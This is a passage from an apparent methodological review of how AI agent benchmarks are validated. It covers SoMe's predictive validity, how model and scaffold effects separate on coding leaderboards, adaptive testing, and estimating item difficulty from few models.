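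Münker and colleagues advise running simulations only in the setting in which the models were fitted and validated. This is sensible, but their evidence for it is indirect. They fitted separate models in English and German by the same method and found that it worked much worse in German. Language may not be the only reason, because before filtering they had 17.8 million English replies and only 185,000 German ones. They did not test a model fitted to American political replies on another language, topic or year, so it is still unknown how much accuracy a fitted model loses in a new setting.

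Later work also gives reasons to judge imitated text by more than its surface features. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, found that fine-tuning with scarce data brought the length and syntax of comments closer to the originals but made the match in meaning worse. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) compared agents' comments with real ones in several languages. A standard similarity score stayed at about 0.84 to 0.85 whatever information the agents had, but it was close to zero when corrected for the similarity of random sentences. Giving agents examples of a user's earlier comments helped more than giving them a profile, which generally made the match worse.

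### Matching, forecasting and useful work

People often use "predicting users" to describe three different results. An agent may match past behaviour that the researchers kept out of its training data, forecast behaviour that has not happened yet, or do useful work on a platform. The third requires some benefit beyond a correct prediction.

Predicting a reply from a conversation the model has partly seen is easier than predicting how a user will react in the future. Suppose a user argues with a senator about one bill for an afternoon and writes ten replies. A random split might put nine in the training data and the tenth in the test set. A model can do well on the tenth by reusing phrases and opinions from the other nine, but those will be little help in predicting what the user writes a month later, when angry about something else.

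Münker and colleagues tested the models on unseen random samples and don't describe a split by date. Their results therefore support a claim about matching, and only for very active users in political discussions.

The Serbian study is harder to classify. The reactions were new to the models, but participants reacted to the posts before answering the survey questions on which their descriptions were based. The agents therefore inferred each reaction partly from information collected later in the same sitting. Someone who had just disliked a post praising the church might, to be consistent, report less trust in the church. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms this is concurrent evidence, and it concerns what people say they would do.

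SoMe's behaviour task supports at most a weak claim about matching. Besides the problem with the random "no" items, agents may see posts made after the interaction they have to predict. Xue and colleagues let agents retrieve a user's published posts but don't mention hiding the later ones, and they may not have hidden the interaction itself. One sample answer in their scoring instructions describes a user who often reposts, so agents evidently see reposts. If the repost an agent has to predict is still among them, the agent can look it up.

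None of the three shows that an agent does useful work. The live trial of RedOne, which reduced users' exposure to harmful posts, comes much closer. Even accurate forecasts may be useless if nobody can act on them. A moderator may still benefit from a mediocre agent that saves an hour a day.

### The validity coefficient

GPT-5.2's MCC of 0.29 measures how well one agent predicts people's reactions. A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores predict agents' later performance. The MCC therefore doesn't show whether agents with higher scores on SoMe would do better work on a platform.

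The usual measure of how well a test predicts a later outcome is the validity coefficient, the correlation between test takers' scores and that outcome. A coefficient of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with the outcome, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. SoMe has no published validity coefficient for any outcome on a live platform.

Two things can make the coefficient look smaller than the relationship the tester wants to know about. One is unreliability, meaning that scores would change if the measurement were repeated. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such random error. The attenuation formula shows its effect:

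$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here r_true is the correlation that perfect measurements would give, r_xx is the reliability of the test and r_yy is the reliability of the outcome.

On SoMe's comment simulation task, for example, the scores of the eight models that finish nearly all their queries have a variance of 3.5 (in squared percentage points). If every model answered 4,000 queries, sampling error would account for about 0.6 of the 3.5, and the reliability would be 0.82. But the scores of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2 appear to come from 400 queries each. If so, the average error variance is about 2.0 and the reliability falls to 0.42.

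Suppose that skill at recognizing authors correlates at 0.80 with success at catching fake accounts on a live platform, and that the platform's measure of success has a reliability of 0.60. With 4,000 queries per model, the expected correlation is 0.80 × √(0.82 × 0.60), or 0.56. With the smaller samples, it falls to 0.80 × √(0.42 × 0.60), or 0.40, even though the agents and their skills are the same.

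A tester can reverse the formula and divide 0.40 by √(0.42 × 0.60), which gives 0.80 again. This corrected figure is useful for judging whether the benchmark measures the right thing, but it would be misleading in an advertisement, because buyers have to choose using the actual scores, errors included. Correcting only for the unreliable outcome gives 0.52, a fairer estimate of how useful those scores are to a buyer.

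People's inconsistency limits how accurately their individual reactions can be predicted. In an earlier study described by Bojić and colleagues, agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. The Serbian participants reacted to each post only once, so nobody knows how far an MCC of 0.29 is from the best possible score. If their reactions had a reliability of 0.60, even a perfect model of their stable tastes could reach a correlation of only about √0.60, or 0.77.

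The other common cause of a small coefficient is a narrow range of test takers. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it says much less about who plays best. For a group that was selected by test score, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

where r is the correlation in the full group and k is the standard deviation of scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter around the line.

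On SoMe's comment simulation, the standard deviation is 8.5 points across all 13 models but only 1.9 across the top eight, so k is about 0.22. If the scores correlated at 0.80 with some outcome among all 13, the expected correlation among the top eight would be just 0.28. (Part of this drop comes from the lower reliability of scores in the narrow group, so applying both formulas to the same scores would count it twice.)

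For someone choosing among the top eight models, 0.28 is the relevant figure. The larger number, which covers all 13, may not be the right one to report, because much of the spread among those models comes from unfinished queries, and few buyers would consider an agent that fails on a third of its tasks.

The Serbian study shows that a ranking of models with similar scores may be unreliable. The four models chosen for the second experiment had scored within 1.5 points of one another in the first, where the scores of all 27 models spanned 13 points. In the second experiment their order reversed completely, with GPT-5.2 moving from fourth place to first and Grok 3 Mini Fast from first to last. A complete reversal of four models has a one in 24 chance of occurring at random. The task had also changed, since agents could no longer choose to do nothing, so the two experiments may have favored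 different behavior.

### Questionnaires that point the wrong way

Low reliability and a narrow range of scores both push a correlation toward zero, but they don't normally make a positive relationship negative. That makes the negative correlations in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) striking.

Researchers gave 17 models three established questionnaires designed for humans, on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted words associated with gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

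The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as a comparison group of 150 people. As theory predicts, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. But reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, changed many models' answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items.

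The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour in the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were both negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words such as "warm" and "generous". For racism, larger models within a family tended to score better on the questionnaire but behave worse in the housing task.

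Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The questionnaire would then partly measure how well a model recognizes sensitive questions. If larger models recognize them better, that could help explain why they looked less racist on the questionnaire.

The size of these correlations is uncertain because only 16 models could be compared on behaviour. With so few models, a correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger, in either direction, to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even the 0.47 correlation between sexism and racism is compatible with a true value near zero. Each trait also had only one behavioural task, and a count of stereotyped words is an imperfect measure of sexism. The results are still strong enough to rule out treating a low questionnaire score as evidence that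 a model will behave well. Whether the questions mean the same thing for models as for people is a separate question of invariance.

The study also shows why a nomological network built only from questionnaires may not be enough to establish validity. The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as expected, but they all used the same kind of question, so a shared habit of answering could have produced the correlations.

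### How to test whether scores predict anything

A convincing study of SoMe's predictive validity would start by recording each agent's model version, scaffold, prompts and benchmark results. The researchers would also publish the outcome they plan to use and the weights for averaging the scores. Otherwise they could try several weightings afterwards and report the one that happened to work. They would have to keep each agent unchanged until the end of the study, because if a developer replaces a model in April, a score from March is weak evidence of how the new one performs.

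Tests should use outcomes that occur after the prediction and matter to someone. In a forecasting test, agents could predict which posts a group of consenting users will repost over the next month. The test should include only posts that the platform shows those users, and agents should see nothing published after predicting. To test usefulness, a platform could randomly assign rumours to agents and measure how much time moderators save and how many errors get through. Letting weak agents label posts in public could harm users, so a first trial might record the labels without displaying them. This would reveal the agents' errors but not how users respond to the labels.

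The outcome also needs a reliability estimate. Comparing each agent's results in odd and even weeks would give one at almost no extra cost.

The study would need far more agents than SoMe tested. If the observed correlation is 0.50, its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.82 with 13 agents, from 0.17 to 0.73 with 30, and from 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. The sample should include mediocre agents as well as leading ones, to avoid a narrow range. Even 100 agents provide less information than these intervals imply if many are versions of the same model.

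Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, offer a partial template. They tested whether four commonsense benchmarks predict how 23 models do on eight other tasks that require reasoning about social situations, implied meaning, time or the physical world. To check whether the relationships held for new models, they left out one of the six model families at a time and predicted its results from the others. The benchmarks consistently predicted results across families for only a few tasks, and revised versions did no better. Because the outcomes were still test scores, a study of deployed agents would also have to measure how real users react.

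Finally, the benchmark should predict performance on the platform better than simpler measures do. Gevers and Daelemans included three benchmarks unrelated to common sense as controls, which helps to rule out general ability as the explanation for a correlation. For SoMe, the obvious measures to compare are a model's average on general benchmarks and its completion rate. If these two numbers predict performance as well as SoMe's eight tasks do, a buyer could skip the eight tasks. The agents should also be compared with a simple baseline, such as a rule based on each user's past reposts or a regression like the one in the Serbian study. Even an excellent validity coefficient would have little practical value if the agent with the highest score still predicted users' reactions less accurately than that baseline.

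## Coding agent leaderboards: separating the model from its scaffold

A coding agent leaderboard scores a language model and its scaffold together, so a high score may come from a good model, a good scaffold or an unusually good match between the two. An employer who hires someone because of a test score gets the person who took the test, but a platform that chooses a model from a leaderboard will often run it in a different scaffold and so may not get the agent that earned the score.

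SoMe ran every model in one scaffold, so its results can't separate these explanations. Some coding agent leaderboards can, at least partly, because they publish results for each task and include models that several teams ran in different scaffolds. The numbers below come from software tasks, so they are evidence about how to separate a model from its scaffold, not about any agent's skill with social media.

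### Three parts of an agent's ability

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass a set of hidden tests. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs from the public leaderboard, each recording one agent's results on all 500 problems.

The analysis starts from the Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, and splits the ability into three parts:

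$$\theta = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{scaffold}} + \delta_{\text{pair}}$$

The model's effect, μ, is the same in every scaffold, and the scaffold's effect, γ, is the same for every model. The pair effect, δ, is how much better or worse a run did than those two effects predict. Suppose μ is 1.0, γ is 0.4, and δ is −0.2 because the scaffold's prompts suit other models better. Then θ is 1.2, and on a task with b = 0.5 the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or 67%. In practice, δ also includes luck and unrecorded differences between runs, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

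Bulut estimated how much each part varies among agents and reported each variance as a share of their sum. A second analysis covered Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents do in a computer terminal. Its 143 runs contain 62,682 attempts, because most agents tried each task five times. The "crossed" rows below include only models run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds run with at least two models. Intervals are in brackets where the paper gives them.

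| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 35 | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

### Why the first split is unreliable

On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose an agent's ability is 1.5 units above average, and neither its model nor its scaffold appears in any other run. The results then show only the sum of the effects of the model, the scaffold and their pairing. The statistical fit divides this sum according to the overall shares, giving about 0.80 to the model, 0.57 to the scaffold and 0.14 to the pairing. Although these numbers look like findings about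 the agent, they come from assuming that the overall shares apply to it.

The crossed runs avoid this problem but leave out almost four fifths of the data. With only 10 models and 10 scaffolds left, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. That range includes the 38% from the full data, so the crossed runs don't rule out the higher figure, although they provide better evidence for a lower one.

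The two splits also cover different sets of models. Scaffold variance is moderately smaller in the crossed runs than in all runs (0.85 compared with 1.19), but model variance is three times as large (5.11 compared with 1.66). If models had varied only as much as they do in the full data, the scaffold's share in the crossed runs would have been 30% instead of 14%. (This and the other calculations below are new, except where a source is named.) A share of variance therefore depends on which agents people happened to submit.

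Terminal-Bench is better evidence because 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold. Its developers also ran many models in a single reference scaffold called Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the model effects without those runs, then compared them with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. The correlation was 0.95 across the 25 models with both estimates, so the model effects do seem to carry over to a scaffold that wasn't used to estimate them.

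Leaderboard data can also contain errors. In two further runs on SWE-bench Verified, the task-by-task files did not match the reported scores. One file listed every task as unsolved, although the agent had reportedly solved 69.6%. Including these two runs would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

### Whether the parts simply add up

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) had used a simpler equation in April, with a model effect and a scaffold effect but no pair effect. They concluded that the two effects combine additively. If they are right, anyone who knows both effects can predict how a model will perform in a scaffold it has never been tested with.

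The equation predicted results well for held-out combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. It gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a baseline that used only how often agents solve each task.

However, this measure barely distinguishes addition from other rules. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the model and scaffold effects with the larger or smaller of the two, accuracy on held-out answers fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Much of that accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so a moderate effect specific to a model-scaffold pair could easily go unnoticed. In their combined data from four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. They also warned that the model and scaffold effects may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialized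 scaffolds.

Liu, Liu and colleagues looked directly for pair effects in 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (September 2026). Each comparison used two scaffolds and two models for which all four combinations existed, and tested whether the first scaffold's lead over the second depended on the model. In six of the nine possible comparisons, the lead changed by more than chance would explain, after a correction for running nine tests.

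In two of them, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with another. A scaffold called Agentless beat one from the company EPAM when both used GPT-4o, but lost to it when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the EPAM scaffold's score relative to Agentless by 75.5 tasks, or 15 percentage points.

This reversal is less secure than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because the test resampled tasks but not runs. EPAM's three submitted runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, and Liu and colleagues averaged them. Their figures combined with Bulut's put EPAM's average lead over Agentless with that model at only a few points. If EPAM had submitted only its weakest run, it would have trailed by about ten points, and Agentless would have won with both models.

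Liu and colleagues also found that an additive equation explained 98.9% of the variance in scores among 20 combinations. This is weak evidence for additivity, since the equation had 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 scores. It would explain about 79% of the variance in random scores, on average.

### How far the three studies agree

Bulut's results reconcile most of this. Statistical tests rejected a purely additive equation on both benchmarks, so some effects are specific to the pairing of model and scaffold, as Liu and colleagues found. But these effects account for only 4% to 9% of the variance, which is why the equation used by Ge and colleagues predicts well without them. When Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, their order changed between scaffolds in 2 of 15 comparisons, and the gaps were small in both.

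The pair effect is small overall but can still matter a lot at the top of a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, it has a standard deviation of 0.54. If one model's effect is 2 units above another's, the weaker model has less than a 1% chance of coming out ahead when both run in the same new scaffold. If the gap is 0.5, the chance is about 26%. Part of the pair effect is noise between runs, so these figures may overstate how often a change of scaffold itself reverses the order of two models.

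The scaffold looks almost as important as the model when measured by range, but less so when measured by variance. In the fit by Liu and colleagues, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 38 percentage points and the best and worst models by 48. A range depends on its two most extreme members, and the comparisons include a very basic 2023 scaffold that retrieves text without working as a full agent. Ge and colleagues estimated that scaffold's effect to be far below all others. Variance depends less on one extreme case, and squaring the differences makes the model's lead look larger.

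The three studies can't show whether scaffolds cause the differences, because teams choose a model and a scaffold together and may spend months tuning one to the other. A team with an excellent scaffold may also have earlier access to the best models. The studies all used public submissions and share much of their data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### When the experimenter chooses the agents

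Controlled experiments avoid self-selected submissions, but their results still depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Average scores ranged from 53% to 63% across the scaffolds but only from 57% to 59% across the models.

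Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on another leaderboard, but their scaffolds ranged from a minimal one with no retries to a full one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the leaderboard results. They claim the ratio only for models of comparable ability. They also counted six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of these involve a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

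*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also crossed three models with three scaffolds, on 642 harder coding tasks, and got nearly the opposite result. The model explained 2.65% of the variance in success and failure, the scaffold 0.29% and their interaction 0.36%. Almost all the rest came from differences between tasks and variation between runs. Excluding tasks and noise, the model accounts for 80% of the remaining variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%. These shares describe raw successes, not ability, so their closeness to Bulut's may be partly a coincidence. Two of the models scored almost the same in every scaffold, while the third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Averaging over the models would have hidden Inkling's unusual sensitivity to the scaffold.

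Scaffolds may matter more or less outside coding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which models' rank order stayed stable across scaffolds but absolute scores became hard to predict. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a test on customer-service conversations, which are probably closer to social media work than coding is. GPT-4o solved 67% of the tasks in one scaffold and 40% in another, which was the worst scaffold for all three models tested. However, the test had only 15 tasks, so the gap was just four tasks.

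Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, provide the broadest comparison. For nine agent benchmarks, they estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a web navigation benchmark to 0.85 for one on scientific programming. Each estimate is very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the range is wide enough that a figure from coding can't be assumed to apply to searching posts or predicting users' reactions.

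### Placing an agent with 25 tasks

Testing every model with every scaffold multiplies the number of runs, and the average run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, according to Ge and colleagues. Adaptive testing, which psychometricians developed for human examinations, can reduce this cost by choosing each task based on the results so far. The next task is usually harder after a success and easier after a failure.

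The method works because a task is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, the information from one task is P(1 − P), where P is the agent's probability of success. This is 0.25 when the agent has an even chance and 0.09 when the task is easy enough that it has a 90% chance.

Bulut replayed this procedure with existing results to see how closely a short test would reproduce the abilities measured with all 500 tasks. The task difficulties came from other runs.

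| Tasks given | Correlation, adaptive choice | Correlation, random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Predictions of an agent's full-benchmark score from 25 adaptively chosen tasks were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. Using the share of 25 random tasks that the agent solved as the estimate gave an average error of 7.0 points. Accounting for the estimated difficulties of those random tasks reduced the error to 4.8 points, so more than half of the improvement came from knowing the difficulties and the rest from choosing the tasks adaptively.

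The correlation of 0.98 is high partly because the agents' scores varied so widely, from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks solved. Twenty-five tasks can distinguish a weak agent from a strong one, but the top thirty submissions in the audit by Liu and colleagues were all within 8.8 points of one another, so an average error of 3.2 points is too large to rank them.

Ge and colleagues shortened the test further by starting with a prediction of the agent's ability, based on other runs of its model and of its scaffold. Before the agent attempted any tasks, this prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten random tasks. The advantage of starting with it had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

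Adaptive testing would save fewer queries on SoMe's yes-or-no tasks, because an agent has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A perfectly chosen query there provides at most 0.09 units of information, compared with 0.25 when guessing is impossible, so a test of the same precision needs nearly three times as many queries. SoMe's maintainers would also need to publish query-by-query results from enough agents to estimate the difficulties. Because adaptive testing chooses queries by difficulty alone, a short test could omit whole types of task unless the tester sets a quota for each.

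### What SoMe's single scaffold can show

Xue and colleagues sensibly used one framework for every model and let each model request tools in its native format. No model could therefore benefit from a better scaffold built by its developer, as models can on SWE-bench Verified.

The equation for ability shows what this achieves. When two models run in the same scaffold, γ is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The difference between their abilities is then

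$$\theta_1-\theta_2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2) + (\delta_1-\delta_2)$$

SoMe's comparison still includes effects specific to each pairing of model and scaffold. It is fair for anyone who will use SoMe's framework, but it generalizes to other scaffolds only if these pair effects are small compared with the differences between models. Checking this would require testing the models with more than one scaffold.

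Some failures in SoMe seem to come from the combination of model and scaffold, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash's stray print commands, which another scaffold could remove. On misinformation detection, Gemini completed only 88.6% of its queries and came seventh with a score of 45.6. If a different scaffold let it finish the rest with the same accuracy, it would score 51.5 and move ahead of DeepSeek-V3 into first place. Xue and colleagues don't report how many of these failures involved print commands, so this only illustrates how much a small repair could change the ranking.

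### A crossed design for social media tasks

A platform that has already chosen a scaffold can test the candidate models in that scaffold only. A researcher who wants to say which model is better in general needs to run the same models in several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues give two models and two scaffolds as the minimum, with the tasks, grading and stopping rules held constant. That is enough to detect a large reversal in the models' ranking, but far too little to estimate how much scaffolds vary.

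A more informative study could look like this:

| Element | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Models | 12, from at least six developers, including some mediocre ones |
| Scaffolds | 6: SoMe's framework as the reference; the same framework with automatic repair of faulty requests; one with a single search tool; one that makes the model check its answer against the posts; two general-purpose agent frameworks |
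| Queries | 300: 100 each from event detection, misinformation detection and comment simulation |
| Repetition | 2 runs of every combination |
| Held constant | Archive, grading, time limits and the model that writes summaries of post clusters |

This comes to 43,200 answers, less than a fifth of the 232,297 needed to run 13 models on all of SoMe's queries. Unlike SoMe, this design keeps the summarizing model constant, which separates skill at choosing events from skill at summarizing posts. The second run helps distinguish a real mismatch between model and scaffold from bad luck, which a single run can't do.

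The reason to spend the budget on scaffolds instead of more queries follows from a formula that Hardy and colleagues use for the reliability of a model ranking:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MQ}^2}{n_q} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_q n_s}}$$

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MQ is the variance due to different queries being easy for different models, σ²_MS is the variance of the pair effects, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. n_q and n_s are the numbers of queries and scaffolds. If the four variances are 1, 1, 0.3 and 3.3, one scaffold and 600 queries give an R of 0.77. Raising the number of queries to 6,000 leaves R at 0.77 because more queries do not reduce the pair effects. Six scaffolds with 100 queries each require the same 600 answers per model as the first design but give an R of 0.94.

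The benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed also ranked complete agents more reliably than the underlying models. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, had reliabilities of at least 0.935, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model reliabilities by no more than about 0.10.

Researchers should fit the equation to each kind of task separately, since a scaffold that helps with event detection may not help with recognizing a commenter. For comment simulation, they also need to add the chance floor, which Bulut's equation lacks because an agent is very unlikely to fix software by guessing. Six scaffolds is still a small sample. In Bulut's simulations with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, intervals meant to contain the true ability of an untried model-scaffold pair 95% of the time did so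 only 82% to 92% of the time. The study would therefore give a rough estimate of how much scaffolds vary and fairly good evidence on whether the models keep their order.

A cheaper design would leave out some combinations of model and scaffold but keep the results connected through shared models and scaffolds. Bulut suggests running every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. SoMe's framework could serve as the reference scaffold. Whoever maintains the results would also need to record the model, the scaffold and the version of each in a standard form. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found a single usable model name for only 61 of 134 submissions.

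## Estimating task difficulty from a small number of models

Adaptive tests and comparisons of agents that answered different questions work only if the tester already knows how difficult each question is. Those difficulties are much easier to estimate for school tests. According to *Scalable Learning of Item Response Theory Models* (2024), PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, has only about 10 to 30 items in each category; very many pupils answer them. SoMe has 17,869 questions but published scores for only 13 models.

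One human data set makes a neat comparison. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, used a test with 31 items and 7,780 test takers. If everyone answered everything, that is 241,180 answers, only slightly more than the 232,297 that 13 models would give to all of SoMe's questions. But the human test has about 251 people for each item, while SoMe has about 1,375 questions for each model. SoMe can therefore measure a model's ability quite precisely, but it has only 13 answers to show how difficult any one question is. More questions wouldn't help, because each new question has an unknown difficulty of its own. (The calculations in this section are new, except where a source is named.)

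### What 13 answers reveal about one question

Suppose the analyst somehow knows every model's ability exactly, and the Rasch model is correct. Each answer then adds the same P(1 − P) units of information, at most 0.25, about the question's difficulty as it does about the model's ability. With N models, the standard error of the difficulty b is

$$SE(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j P_j(1-P_j)}} \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.25\,N}}$$

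The standard error of a question's estimated difficulty is at least 0.55 logits (the unit of difficulty and ability) with 13 models, but can be as low as 0.06 with 1,000 people. At a standard error of 0.55, a question with an estimated difficulty of 0 has a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 1.1, so a model with an ability of 0 could have anywhere from a 25% to a 75% chance of answering it correctly. Two questions whose true difficulties differ by half a logit would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

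That is the best case, in which every model has an even chance of success. If the models' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected error is about 0.61 for a question of average difficulty and 0.82 for a hard one with b = 2.

Guessing makes difficulty even harder to estimate. On a yes-or-no question, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 75% of the time, and its answer adds 0.125² / (0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.083 units of information about the difficulty. A model whose ability is two units below the difficulty adds only 0.011, because its 56% success rate is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. SoMe has 11,000 yes-or-no questions, well over half the benchmark.

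| Test takers | Smallest possible error, no guessing | Error on a yes-or-no question, ability equal to difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Some AI benchmarks reach the lower rows of the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had answers from 192 language models to more than 5,000 safety questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 open models to calibrate MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. But a model can answer a multiple-choice question in one short reply, whereas an agent may need a dozen searches to complete a task.

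### Questions that every model gets right

If all 13 models answer a question correctly, its difficulty has no finite estimate. If every model has an ability of 0, the chance that all 13 succeed is 19% at a difficulty of −2, 79% at −4 and 97% at −6. A lower difficulty always fits the answers better, so the estimate is minus infinity. It is plus infinity if every model fails.

Large human tests almost never include a task at which every test taker succeeds. When each test taker has a 90% chance of success, 13 independent test takers all succeed 25% of the time, but the chance that 1,000 all do is practically zero.

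Bayesian software does return a number, because the analyst also supplies a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing any answers. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty in the example is −1.8. With a standard deviation of 2, it is −2.8. The answers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. The prior also affects the estimates for other questions. With 13 models, the narrower prior has at least 24% of the weight in a typical estimate, compared with 0.4% with 1,000 equally informative models.

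Another option is to drop such questions. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this with Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and kept only the tasks that at least one model had solved. They considered difficulty estimates for the others unreliable. This is reasonable for calibration, but it removes the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to show whether the next models have improved.

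### Simulations with known answers

In practice, analysts have to estimate abilities and difficulties at the same time, and they never learn the true values. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using simulated data. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, treated them as the true values, and generated artificial tables of right and wrong answers under three common IRT models. They then tested how well four estimation tools supported conclusions about model rankings, predicted performance and item properties across 18,000 simulation conditions.

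Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, so it doesn't have to estimate each model's ability while it calibrates the items. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of plausible sets of values. Variational inference replaces those draws with a faster approximation. The "pseudo-Siamese" estimator uses neural networks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues applied it in *Lost in Benchmarks?* to results from only 12 models on 11 benchmarks.

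Classical estimators can become infeasible when a benchmark is large. Scalable estimators still run, but they can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. SoMe has many questions and few models, so it could face both problems.

Older, standard software packages for estimating difficulty may reach a wrong solution, or none, when a benchmark has too many items. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) therefore used at most 500 items at a time, and it recommends fewer than 1,000. Six of SoMe's eight tasks have more than 1,000 items.

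The shape of the ability distribution matters because models are informative only about questions near their own level. Suppose five models have an ability of −2 and eight have an ability of 2. For a question with a difficulty of 0, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 0.86 even when the abilities are known, because no model is close to that level. An estimator that assumes a bell curve would also be wrong about these abilities, since a bell curve puts most models in the middle, where this example has none. SoMe's models may be split somewhat like this, since five leave many queries unfinished and eight finish nearly all of them.

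Rankings can suffer as well, even when each agent answers thousands of questions. They don't under the Rasch model if every agent answers the same questions, because the ranking then depends only on the number of right answers. But models with a discrimination parameter give some questions more weight than others. Suppose three questions are equally informative, but the software estimates their discriminations as 2, 0.5 and 0.5. An agent that gets only the first question right will rank above an agent that gets only the other two right.

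Jiang and colleagues found that these failures can happen in small calibrations, not that they always do. They conclude that trustworthy use depends on the sample size and on diagnostic checks. For SoMe, the arithmetic above already rules out precise difficulty estimates for single questions, whatever software the analyst uses.

### Running the same model again

A developer with 13 models might run each one five times to get a larger sample. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) notes that repeated queries may reduce noise but don't create additional independent test takers.

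The reason is that models have quirks on particular questions. One model may have seen the fact-check of a certain rumour during training, and it will have seen it on the second run too. As a rough approximation, let σ be the standard deviation of these quirks on the ability scale, N the number of models and R the number of runs of each. Then

$$SE(b) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + 4/R}{N}}$$

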